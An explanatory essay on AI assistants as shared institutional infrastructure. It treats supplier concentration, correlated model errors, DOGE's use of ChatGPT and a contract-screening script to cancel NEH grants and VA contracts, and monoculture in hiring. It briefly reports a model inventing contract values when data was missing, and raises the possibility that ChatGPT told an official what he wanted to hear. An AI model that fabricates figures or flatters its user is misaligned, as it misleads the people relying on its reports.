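# AI assistants as shared infrastructure for institutions: dependence, concentration and control

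## What a shared assistant layer does for an institution

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions, summarise documents and, increasingly, carry out tasks in other software. Staff at hospitals, government agencies, universities and firms now do part of their daily work through assistants, which connect them to the institution's mail, files, accounts and outside suppliers. The *assistant layer* consists of the assistants and the models and connectors they rely on. When many institutions buy the same few products, and those products run on the same few models, the institutions share this layer, and one fault or one supplier's decision can affect them all at once.

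*AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) sorts assistants by what they can do into three levels, each adding to the one before. A chatbot answers only from what its model learned in training. An answer engine also looks up current information and writes its answer from what it finds. A task-executing agent can also act on other companies' services for the user, for example by booking or buying. One product often spans much of this range. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of thirty prominent products, warns that the same chat window may simply answer one request and act on the web for the next, and that users may not anticipate which they will get.

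### One request through a hospital

One example is a supplies manager at a large hospital on a Monday morning. The hospital is invented, but its assistant does things that current products do.

*Attention allocation* is deciding which items people in an institution see and in what order. For example, an assistant might read two hundred messages that arrived over the weekend, put a wholesaler's warning about a shortage of infusion tubing at the top, gather the routine items into a digest and hide several dozen automatic alerts. To do this, it needs permission to read the mailbox. A *permission* is a rule that sets which data a person or agent may read and which actions they may take. By ordering the messages, the assistant commits staff time. If it buries the wholesaler's warning, nobody works on the shortage until a ward runs out of tubing.

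The manager then asks what the hospital can do about the tubing. The assistant finds the purchasing policy, which allows an emergency order from a second wholesaler up to a fixed sum, and two old contracts with that wholesaler. This is *retrieval*, which means finding passages in stored documents and giving them to a model so that it can answer from them. The documents are in *systems of record*, the software that holds an institution's authoritative data, such as its mail, patient files or accounts. The assistant's permission is now much broader, because contracts contain negotiated prices and the neighbouring folders may contain personnel files. The search also uses some computing capacity, which the hospital pays for. Errors can be hard to notice, because a model will write an equally fluent answer from a policy that the hospital replaced last year.

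Last, the assistant drafts an order, the manager approves it, and the assistant submits it in the purchasing system. The assistant is now working as an *agent*, an AI system that carries out steps in other software for a user. The manager has authority to spend up to, say, £20,000 and lets the agent use part of that authority, which is called a *delegation*. The agent presents an *access token*, a digital credential that lets software use an account within set permissions without the password. The order commits money, and anyone who holds the token can also use the account within those permissions for as long as the token stays valid.

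Some mistakes in these roles are easier to catch than others. A wrong order shows up in the accounts. Anyone who doubts an answer can check the policy it came from, if the assistant names it. But if the assistant never surfaces a message, nobody has a reason to look for it.

### The parts underneath and who controls them

The manager sees one window. Behind it lie several products, often from different companies.

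| Part | What it does in the example | Who can change or stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assistant | Sorts the inbox, takes requests, plans the steps | Its supplier, through features and terms; the hospital's administrators, who can switch it off for staff |
| Connectors | Carry data and commands between the assistant and the mail, contract and purchasing systems | The supplier of each system of record, which sets the conditions of access; the hospital, which grants and revokes permissions |
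| Foundation model | Produces the summaries, answers and drafts | The model's developer; sometimes the assistant's supplier or the hospital, by picking another model |
| Cloud | Supplies the computers that run the model | The cloud company |

A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose AI model on which many different assistants run. The model alone cannot take actions such as ordering tubing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the model, which generates outputs, from the agent, which adds what is needed to choose and carry out actions, and from the deployed service, which also includes infrastructure, permissions and organisational responsibilities.

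According to the AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry, Microsoft's agents read an organisation's emails, chats and files, act within Microsoft 365 applications, and run on several models, including GPT-4 and Claude, which change with updates. Customers who build their own agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio can choose a model from a dropdown menu that Microsoft controls. In *Microsoft Begins Rolling Out More Model and Agent Options for M365 Copilot*, Foley (2025) reported in September 2025 that the company was adding two Claude models alongside the product's core OpenAI models. By contrast, Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's agents select a model automatically and support only OpenAI's models.

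Stopping an agent can also be difficult. Of the thirty products in the Index, twenty have a documented way to pause or stop an agent, and four that can run on their own have no documented way to do so. On some enterprise platforms, customers can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. On such a platform, the hospital could not stop a faulty ordering agent without also losing its inbox sorting.

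In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. When a hospital uses an assistant, the cloud company is upstream of the model's developer, and both are upstream of the hospital, which may not have a contract with either. Cen and colleagues traced such links through more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. Their map omits private deals, so a hospital that wants to know which companies its assistant relies on may have to ask the supplier.

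### When a tool becomes infrastructure

Star and Ruhleder (1996), in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, proposed asking *when* something is infrastructure instead of what it is. They found the common image of infrastructure as whatever other things run on, like tracks under trains, misleading. A cook uses the water system to make dinner, a plumber works on its pipes, and a city planner treats it as a variable in an equation. The hospital's assistant may likewise be infrastructure to the supplies manager and a daily repair task to the technician who maintains its connectors.

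Star and Ruhleder list eight properties that identify infrastructure. It sits inside other structures and arrangements, and it supports tasks without having to be reassembled each time. It reaches beyond a single event or site. Newcomers learn to take it for granted as they become members of the group. It shapes its users' habits and is shaped by them, as happened with the typewriter's keyboard layout. It embodies standards, which let it plug into other systems. It grows on an installed base, as optical fibre follows old railway lines, and it becomes visible when it breaks.

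An assistant is a tool when a manager first tries it on some meeting notes. It has become infrastructure by the time a purchasing office has stopped maintaining its own index of contracts and new staff find documents by asking the assistant. Standards contribute to this change, especially the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting assistants to other software. People stop noticing the assistant until it breaks down, as happened in the outages of 3 September 2026.

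None of this happens just because the software is good. Star and Ruhleder spent three years among biologists who were supposed to adopt a common electronic library for research on a tiny worm. Most of those they interviewed liked the system, but most had not signed on. Many used the World Wide Web, which was then new, instead. A mid-2025 McKinsey survey, cited by Staufer and colleagues, found that 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with AI agents. Companies can experiment with a tool without relying on it, so the figure is weak evidence of how many had come to depend on agents.

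### Attention as the scarce resource

Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a reason to take the hospital assistant's inbox sorting seriously, even though it looks like the most trivial of its tasks. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), he argued that information consumes the attention of its recipients, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In the passages that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints, he adds that recipients bear most of the cost, and recalls asking friends to work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time spent reading it.

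A new information system therefore reduces the demand on an organisation's attention only if it absorbs more of the information that people used to receive than it produces. *Information and Attention*, a short essay on the talk, quotes two ways Simon thought a system could do this. It can receive and store information so that people don't have to, which is roughly what retrieval makes possible, or it can filter and condense material so that it takes less time to read, as the sorted inbox does. Assistants can also increase the demand on attention. If every department uses one to write more and longer reports, each author saves time but the hospital as a whole has more to read.

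For Simon, the crucial design question was how much information the system would keep away from the rest of the organisation. The assistant therefore helps by withholding information, which makes its work awkward to supervise. A manager can check what it hid only by reading it, which uses up the time the assistant saved. A partial solution is for someone to read one hidden message in fifty and count the mistakes.

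Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* lists control systems, communication, corporate governance and incentives among the mechanisms that steer attention inside organisations. An institution largely sets these itself, but when a hospital buys an assistant, a supplier that has never seen its wards determines much of how information is ranked for staff.

### The case for a common layer

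The economic argument starts with search costs. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) uses the example of hiring a caterer. An agent can check details that would otherwise require a phone call, and can reveal a mismatch before the food arrives. For the hospital, the equivalent is asking six wholesalers which kinds of tubing they have in stock. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, extend the argument to the costs of communicating and contracting. They also expect new frictions, such as congestion when agents flood a market with requests, and sellers making prices harder to compare. They leave the net effect as an empirical question, which seems right because the argument so far rests more on theory than on measurement.

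Even if dealing with outsiders becomes cheaper, an institution may not find it easier to change its own systems. *The Headless Firm* (2026) starts from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation that firms do things in-house because finding partners, negotiating and enforcing contracts all cost money. Agents may cut those costs, but the cost of switching systems of record can keep large parts of an organisation's software tied together. The hospital might still need a year to move its accounts, even if it could compare wholesalers in seconds.

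A common layer also gives an institution one place to enforce permissions. *The Three-Ring Architecture* (Álvarez-Teleña and Díez-Fernández, 2026) compares such a layer to a computer's operating system, which decides what each program may use and which no program can bypass. Both writers belong to SciTheWorld, the company whose architecture they describe, so their report of its success deserves caution, but the argument doesn't depend on that report. If a hospital writes the rule "no order above £20,000 without a second signature" once, in a layer that every agent must pass through, it doesn't have to trust each department to set up the rule in each product. The paper adds that the rule has to be kept outside the language model, because a model can respond differently to the same input. The drawback of a single rulebook is that an error in it applies everywhere.

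Staufer and colleagues point out that if most agents run on a handful of models, evaluators can concentrate on understanding those few. This saves some work, but they stress that an agent's risks also depend on its tools and its freedom to act. A test of the model alone would not reveal that the hospital's agent can submit an order twice. Developers publish little that would fill this gap. For 25 of the 30 products, they disclose no internal safety results, and for 23, no information about third-party testing is public.

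Some staff who might use a shared assistant layer want it to help them find and read their organisation's existing work. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted between March and May 2025 with 15 technology leaders and specialists, eleven of them at environmental organisations and the rest in humanitarian and development work. One, a director at an international NGO, wanted "an AI layer that can search across everything we have done as an organization", because people rely on personal knowledge of where things are. Another spoke of an "AI brain". Several hoped that automatic translation would let country offices read one another's reports.

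Six of the 15 also asked for more control over the systems in their core work, including where those systems process sensitive data and who may examine the outputs. Some suggested a register of the models in use, internal audit trails and oversight committees. Participants wanted people to keep making the decisions that affect vulnerable communities.

These wishes are in tension. An assistant that searches everything must have access to everything, and few of these organisations can build their own. Nine of the interviewees already reported considerable dependence on outside AI companies. One preferred Microsoft's Copilot because the data stayed in the organisation's existing Microsoft storage, a sensible choice that nonetheless makes the organisation depend on Microsoft for its assistant as well as its storage. The sample is small, leans towards large international NGOs and was recruited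 through a professional network that the researchers collaborate with, so it shows what informed insiders hope for but not how common those hopes are.

### How many products rest on three model families

The 2025 AI Agent Index provides the best count of what these products are built on. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates, which they found by running research queries through language models and checked against other lists. To qualify, a product had to work with limited supervision, pursue high-level goals over several steps, act on its surroundings and handle varied tasks. It also needed either high public interest or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or had a recognised place in the field, for example as a signatory of certain safety commitments. It had to be publicly available, usable without engineering skill and general in purpose. Thirty products qualified as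 of 31 December 2025: twelve chat applications, five browser agents and thirteen enterprise platforms. Seven members of the team then recorded 45 items of public information about each.

Staufer and colleagues report, without giving an exact number, that nearly all of the thirty products rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Only those three companies and the Chinese developers run models of their own. "Nearly all" may be an overstatement, because five of the products come from companies incorporated in China. If those five use only their own models, at most 25 of the 30 rely on the three families.

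Nine products, all enterprise platforms, let the customer choose among models from different suppliers. This weakens the finding but does not overturn it, because the choice is often among the same three suppliers. For example, the AI Agent Index's *Glean Agents* entry describes a product that searches and edits a company's information and appears to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

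The Index counts products without weighting them by use, so it does not show what share of hospitals or agencies depends on any one model. Its criteria favour large developers and exclude specialised systems, such as those a hospital might buy for clinical notes. Market share also suggests concentration. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, repeats an estimate that the same three companies make up 80% of the market for foundation models.

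### Dependence, concentration and shared failure

*Dependence* is how much an institution's work suffers when it loses the assistant layer, and how long the layer takes to replace. A hospital depends only a little on its assistant if its buyers can switch to ordering by telephone within an hour. It depends heavily on the assistant if it has closed its purchasing desk, even when it keeps the full legal right to switch the assistant off.

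*Concentration* is the degree to which many institutions rely on the same few suppliers, models or protocols. It is a property of the whole group and can arise without any member choosing it. Ten hospitals may each pick the best-rated assistant and so end up with the same one. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which is about British financial regulation, describes this as individually reasonable decisions turning into a collective vulnerability.

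*Correlated error* is the tendency of different decision makers or models to be wrong on the same items. Suppose the hospital uses a second model to check the first, and each misreads 5% of invoices. If their errors are independent, both will misread the same invoice 0.25% of the time. If they misread the same invoices, the figure is 5% and the check is useless. Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee independent errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) therefore lists correlated behaviour and reliance on a few providers as separate risks.

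A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that stops several supposedly separate services at once. For example, if a hospital keeps a spare assistant from another company but both run in the same data centre, a power failure there stops both. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most application developers keep a backup model from a different provider ready to take over, which helps as long as the two models share no essential dependencies.

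Adding more agents on the same model reduces risk only up to a point. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee, shows that when agents share a foundation model, the expected loss in the worst cases has a floor that remains however many agents are added. A simpler textbook formula illustrates why. If each of N agents has losses with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average loss is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]. As N rises, this falls toward ρσ² but not below it. With a correlation of 0.3, the average loss of a hundred agents still has about 31% of the variance of a single agent's loss.

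A *control point* is a place where one party can change, limit or stop what the layer does for everyone who relies on it. Cen and colleagues call much the same thing a chokepoint. For example, a mail provider that revokes the access tokens of outside software stops every assistant that uses them to read mail. This can protect the hospital if a thief has the tokens, but it can also be a serious loss if the provider simply wants to sell its own assistant.

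An institution can also set up its own control point, called a *multi-model gateway*. This is software, controlled by the institution or a contractor, that can send the same request to models from different suppliers. If one developer has an outage or changes its terms, a hospital with a gateway can redirect its requests the same afternoon. The gateway does not protect against errors that the models share, and if it fails, every assistant that runs through it fails too.

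## Choosing what to fund and what to read: US grants and contracts in 2025

The hospital assistant in the previous section sorted a weekend's messages. In spring 2025, US officials used the same kind of general-purpose model to find grants and contracts to cancel, a sorting task with much more at stake. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House office that President Trump set up in January 2025 to cut federal spending. At one agency, a DOGE employee asked ChatGPT questions, and at another, a DOGE programmer wrote a script that sent contract text to a language model.

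### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and teaching. Expert panels, agency staff and an advisory council normally review applications before the chair decides. The agency almost never terminated a grant. One senior official who had worked there for about two decades could recall only a couple of cases, and his examples involved grantees who had broken the terms of their award.

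*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), a federal judge's ruling in the grantees' lawsuits, gives the fullest account of what changed in 2025. The judge could draw on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Agency staff first rated every grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and to related subjects that the president had newly ordered agencies to stop funding. In March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over. Neither had worked in government or administered grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

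Fox then used ChatGPT to find reasons for cancelling grants that the agency's staff had marked "not applicable". For each one, he submitted a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to start with yes or no and explain the answer in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications, the expert reviews or the projects' websites.

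ChatGPT answered yes for a scholarly edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome, because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also answered yes for repairing a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for digitising old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Other answers fitted the label better. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, the worst single outbreak of anti-Black violence in the years after the American Civil War. ChatGPT's reason was that the massacre had significantly affected Black civil rights.

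Fox combined these answers with the staff's ratings to make the final lists. McMahon found that DOGE terminated 1,057 grants solely because this process had linked them to DEI. The lists included about 1,477 grants to cancel, and only about 40 from President Biden's term survived. The cancelled grants were worth more than $100 million in funds that Congress had approved. DOGE claimed savings of $163 million.

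These totals suggest that ChatGPT had little effect on which grants survived. DOGE cancelled about 97% of the grants on its lists, including roughly 400 without a DEI label, so a "no" from ChatGPT gave a grant little protection. The answers were more useful as written reasons for cancelling grants. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have given the answers it inferred Fox wanted. This is possible but untested, and the wording of the question is a simpler explanation, because nearly every humanities project relates "at all" to somebody's culture or identity.

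Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, was best placed to catch the mistakes, but he did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but said the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. Fox sent the termination letters from an outside email account, with a signature that DOGE staff had typed for McDonald. When lawyers later showed McDonald some of the rationales, he agreed that several did not identify anything related to DEI.

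### The government's defence and the rulings

According to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026), government lawyers argued that the cuts lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced discretionary spending. They also argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing and so raised no constitutional problem. McMahon rejected this, writing that "ChatGPT was the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could identify a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

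On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful for three reasons. The government had penalised grantees for their perceived viewpoints and their association with the previous administration, which violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. It had used race, religion, sex and other protected traits to choose which grants to terminate, which violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. And Congress had never given DOGE any power over these grants, which would make the terminations unlawful even if Fox had read every application himself. McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters, but did not order it to pay the grantees immediately.

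The ruling is not final, because the government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case history, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear a related case about $59 million in grants to University of California researchers, Mint reported in *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*. This left in place a lower court's interim finding that the government had probably violated the First Amendment. The government's argument in that case was more substantial than the one about ChatGPT. It argued that a government which subsidises speech may fund only projects that match its own views, and that the lower court's ruling would "hamstring every future administration". The Supreme Court's refusal does not settle whether a government may do this, so the appeal in the NEH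 case could still succeed.

Only a lawsuit revealed how DOGE had chosen the grants. One version of the termination letter cited the president's agenda and the government's "fiscal priorities", and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which described the use of AI. After McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. A grantee who had only the letter could not have challenged ChatGPT's assessment of the project, because the letter did not disclose that ChatGPT had been used.

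### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care and benefits to former members of the US military, and it buys many services from private companies. In June 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that DOGE had used an AI tool to look for VA contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote the tool. He marked contracts he considered inessential as "munchable". According to Truthout, which reprinted the investigation, his code relied on outdated, inexpensive models.

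The script first had a model extract basic information about each contract, then had it judge whether the contract was "munchable". ProPublica examined the code and found that in both steps the model received only the contract's first 10,000 characters, a few pages. Anything later in the document, such as a price schedule or a list of the clinics that used a service, could not affect the answer.

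The instructions were also unclear. The prompt, parts of which appear in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, told the model to spare medical-record systems and other health-care technology "directly supporting patient care". It relied on categories such as "core medical/benefits" and "necessary consultant" without defining them. According to ProPublica's analysis, quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the AI Prompts DOGE Used to “Munch” Contracts*, one result was that the script marked a contract for internet service as cancellable. A hospital cannot work for long without the internet, but whether a network connection supports patients "directly" depends on what the rule was meant to cover.

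Some errors were simpler. The script valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, over $34 billion in total, although Truthout notes that some were worth as little as $35,000. Sorting the results by value would have shown the same figure more than a thousand times in a row.

Lavingia accepted that "mistakes were made", but said VA staff later corrected the errors caused by showing the model only part of each contract. If so, the script was a rough first filter, and the department's employees made the real decisions. Critics doubted that this check worked. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled a contract to maintain a gene-sequencing device after the script flagged it. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate. According to PilieroMazza, a law firm that advised affected contractors, the department had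 reported more than 445 terminations. ProPublica reported that a review by Democratic members of the Senate's veterans committee counted 655 and found significant errors in the department's own lists.

Neither total measures the script's mistakes, because its recommendations were only part of the basis for the cancellations. The department might also have been able to do without a contract that the script flagged for a bad reason. To test Lavingia's defence, an outsider would need to know which contracts the script flagged, which of those the staff kept and why they cancelled the rest. Nobody outside the department can do that without an accurate list of cancellations.

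### Which mistakes a better model would have fixed

One expert told ProPublica that off-the-shelf language models were not very reliable for something this complex. That concern is reasonable, but one could reply that newer models are better. A useful test is to imagine a flawless reader given the same text and instructions as the model.

At the humanities agency, this reader would probably have answered no for the Roman laws and the Boston Pops. Those were the model's errors, although the question made them more likely. The reader would still have answered yes for the Colfax Massacre documentary, because the criterion was only whether a project related to DEI at all. A more capable model would have applied that criterion more consistently. Better answers also would not have saved the hundreds of grants that DOGE cancelled without a DEI label.

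The programmer gave the model only the first few pages of each contract document, so it could not have found a price on page 40. It could have reported that the price was missing, but it invented one. The error therefore resulted from both the missing pages and the model's made-up value. Responsibility for the internet contract is harder to assign, because two careful people could read "directly supporting patient care" differently, and they would have had to ask somebody who knew what the department wanted to protect to settle the disagreement.

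The institutions were entirely responsible for the missing review. At the NEH, McDonald objected and DOGE overruled him. At the VA, some review apparently took place, but the department has not shown how much that review corrected. A better model would not have changed either arrangement, and it might have made review less likely, since people have less reason to check answers that usually look sensible.

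### Why an accurate screen can be wrong most of the time

Even if the question were clear and the text complete, an arithmetic problem would remain. Suppose an agency has 10,000 contracts and can do without 5% of them. It uses a screen that flags 90% of the dispensable contracts and clears 90% of the necessary ones. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published such accuracy figures for the VA script.

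| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispensable | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Necessary | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,400 flagged contracts, 950 are necessary, so about 68% of the flags are wrong. The screen flags only a small share of the necessary contracts, but there are nineteen times as many of them as dispensable ones. In general, if a share *p* of the contracts is dispensable, and the screen flags a share *s* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then the proportion of flags that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Here that is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%.

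The reliability of the flags depends as much on the share of contracts that are dispensable as on the quality of the screen. If half the contracts were dispensable, about 90% of the same screen's flags would be correct. An official who believes an agency is full of waste will therefore expect the flags to be reliable and see little reason to check them. But if only 5% of the contracts are dispensable, the screen would have to cut the share of necessary contracts it wrongly flags from 10% to below 5% for most of its flags to be correct.

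Careful reviewers could still make this screen useful. They would read the 1,400 flagged contracts instead of all 10,000, keep the 950 necessary ones and cancel the other 450. If they approved every flag, the agency would lose 950 services it needs.

Reviewers who read only the flagged contracts will never find the 50 dispensable ones that the screen missed. As with the hospital's hidden messages, someone would have to check a sample of the unflagged ones. About one in 172 of the 8,600 unflagged contracts is dispensable, so a random sample of 500 would turn up about three. That is enough to show that the screen misses some dispensable contracts, but it gives only a rough idea of how many.

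How much these hidden errors matter depends on what the screen is for. When an agency is looking for cuts, a missed item is a contract it keeps paying for, which wastes money but doesn't close a clinic. If the agency used the same screen to choose which grant applications its experts should read, a missed item would be a good proposal that no expert read. The applicant would be rejected, and the agency would have no record of a mistake. If many institutions used the same model for this, they might all overlook the same proposal.

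### A pilot that left the human reading in place

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the largest conferences in the field, used AI differently to review papers for its 2026 meeting, AAAI-26. In the first stage of review, each paper received one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human reviews. Under the pilot's rules, the AI review included no score and did not replace any human reviewer, and people made every acceptance decision.

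*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' report on the pilot, says the system reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. Authors and committee members who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on some points, including technical accuracy and suggestions for improving the research. This is encouraging, but the survey measured participants' opinions of the reviews and does not establish that the conference accepted better papers.

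The errors do less harm in this design because human reviewers also read the paper. They can reject a flaw that the AI review invents, and they may still find a real one that it misses. A confident AI review might sway a reviewer who is short of time, or lead one to read less closely, so the rules alone do not guarantee independent judgement.

The design also doesn't reduce the amount of reading. It gave the conference almost 23,000 extra documents, and an agency with too many contracts and too few staff may not have time for that. A version with less reading would use AI after people have proposed a list of cuts, to search each full contract for reasons to keep it. Staff would then have extra reading only for the contracts they were about to cancel, where a mistake would do the most damage.

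### Do these cases show AI destroying institutions?

The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey take a much darker view of AI in institutions. In their late 2025 essay *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decision-making and isolate people from one another, and that civic institutions such as universities, the free press and the rule of law are unlikely to survive this. On their account, institutions work because people in defined roles cooperate, challenge one another and answer for their decisions. When an institution hands judgements to AI, its members get less practice in making them, and it loses some of the disagreement that helps it notice mistakes and adapt.

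The humanities grants fit the part about decision-making well. Expert panels, staff, a council and a chair had all helped award the grants, and DOGE cancelled them based on one-sentence answers and its own lists. But Fox and Cavanaugh had set out to bypass the usual process, and they could have done so without AI. Fox's first lists came from keyword searches. In the University of California case, Mint reported, researchers complained that a keyword approach had caught projects with phrases like "Leaf Diversity" in their titles. ChatGPT added a plausible written reason for each grant with little effort. This made a mass cancellation look more like a review of individual projects, including to McDonald, who did not know where the reasons came from.

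The evidence on expertise is weaker. The agency's reviewers could still judge proposals, but DOGE didn't consult them. At the VA, if Lavingia is right, experienced staff caught at least some of the script's errors, so their expertise was still useful. Hartzog and Silbey are concerned about a slower process, in which an institution relies on AI for so long that it no longer trains or employs people who could correct the AI. Both episodes ended within months, too soon to show whether that happens.

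The AAAI pilot counts against the strongest form of Hartzog and Silbey's argument, because the organisers added AI without removing anyone's role. One round of reviewing cannot rule out a gradual loss of skill, and a conference facing rising submissions might later use fewer human reviewers. For now, the three cases support a narrower claim. AI makes it easier to bypass an institution's experts, but whether anyone does so depends on the rules and on who has the power to enforce them.

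## One model behind many decisions: experiments in hiring and purchasing

The mistakes in the humanities grants and the veterans' contracts each stayed within one agency. If ten agencies had asked the same model the same question, a project that one of them cancelled by mistake would probably have lost its funding from the other nine too. Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field grows the same crop. A shared model can also stop working for everyone at once, as in the outages of 3 September 2026, but the experiments below concern models that are running normally.

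Most of this research is about hiring, where one person applies to many institutions in turn.

### A better screen that leaves both firms worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even in ordinary times, not only when the algorithm is applied to unfamiliar cases. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that is more accurate than its own ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does best to use it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

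An invented example shows how this can happen. Two hospitals each need a purchasing clerk, and three people apply, two suitable and one not. A hospital's own interviewers rank the unsuitable person first 20% of the time, second 30% and last 50%. The algorithm never ranks that person first, but ranks them second 50% of the time and last 50%. The two suitable people are equally good, and each is equally likely to rank above the other. The table gives the chance that a hospital hires the unsuitable person.

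| | Other hospital interviews | Other hospital uses the algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This hospital interviews | 24% | 27.5% |
| This hospital uses the algorithm | 10% | 25% |

The algorithm lowers a hospital's own risk whatever the other hospital does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 25% risk, slightly higher than the 24% it had with interviews.

The algorithm does worse than human interviewers on the second hire. The hospital that goes first always gets a suitable clerk from the algorithm, but the other has to take the algorithm's second choice, who is unsuitable half the time. Its own interviewers, though less accurate overall, would have picked the unsuitable person only 35% of the time at that point. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that wants to hire two people. After hiring its first choice, the committee can take the second name on its list or meet the next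 day to rank the remaining candidates again. Under their conditions, it should rank them again.

The losses in their examples are small. In one, the two firms' hires are worth about 4% less than without the algorithm. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or even helps, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm is better for everyone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. Their result is a good reason not to assume that firms benefit as a group when each becomes more accurate, but it doesn't show that employers are losing much.

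### Ten employers and one applicant

The stakes are much higher for individual applicants. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. The chance that all ten reject the same person depends on how many separate judgements the employers make in total.

| | Separate judgements | Chance that all ten reject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All ten make independent errors | 10 | 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million |
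| Six share one model and four are independent | 5 | 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125 |
| All ten share one model | 1 | 0.2, or 1 in 5 |

Applicants receive an average of two wrongful rejections each in every row. With independent errors, most qualified applicants get a few rejections and some offers. With one shared model, four in five get no wrongful rejections and one in five gets ten.

No employer could discover this from its own records, because each would find the same 20% error rate in all three cases. Only someone who followed applicants from one employer to the next would see the difference.

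### How often models make the same mistake

Real employers may use different models, so it matters how independent those models' errors are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, which give many models the same multiple-choice questions. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford University's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For the third, the researchers asked 20 models to rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the pairs by hand for comparison.

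Two good models often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Each Helm question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the models agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On the CVs, a typical pair of models from different companies differed from the human ratings in similar ways, with a correlation of about 0.65.

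On the Hugging Face questions, two models agreed more often if they came from the same company (by about 7 percentage points) or had the same underlying architecture (by about 8). Models of similar size also agreed more. Two accurate models shared more errors than two weak ones, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Institutions that each choose one of the best available models may therefore get less variety than the list of suppliers suggests.

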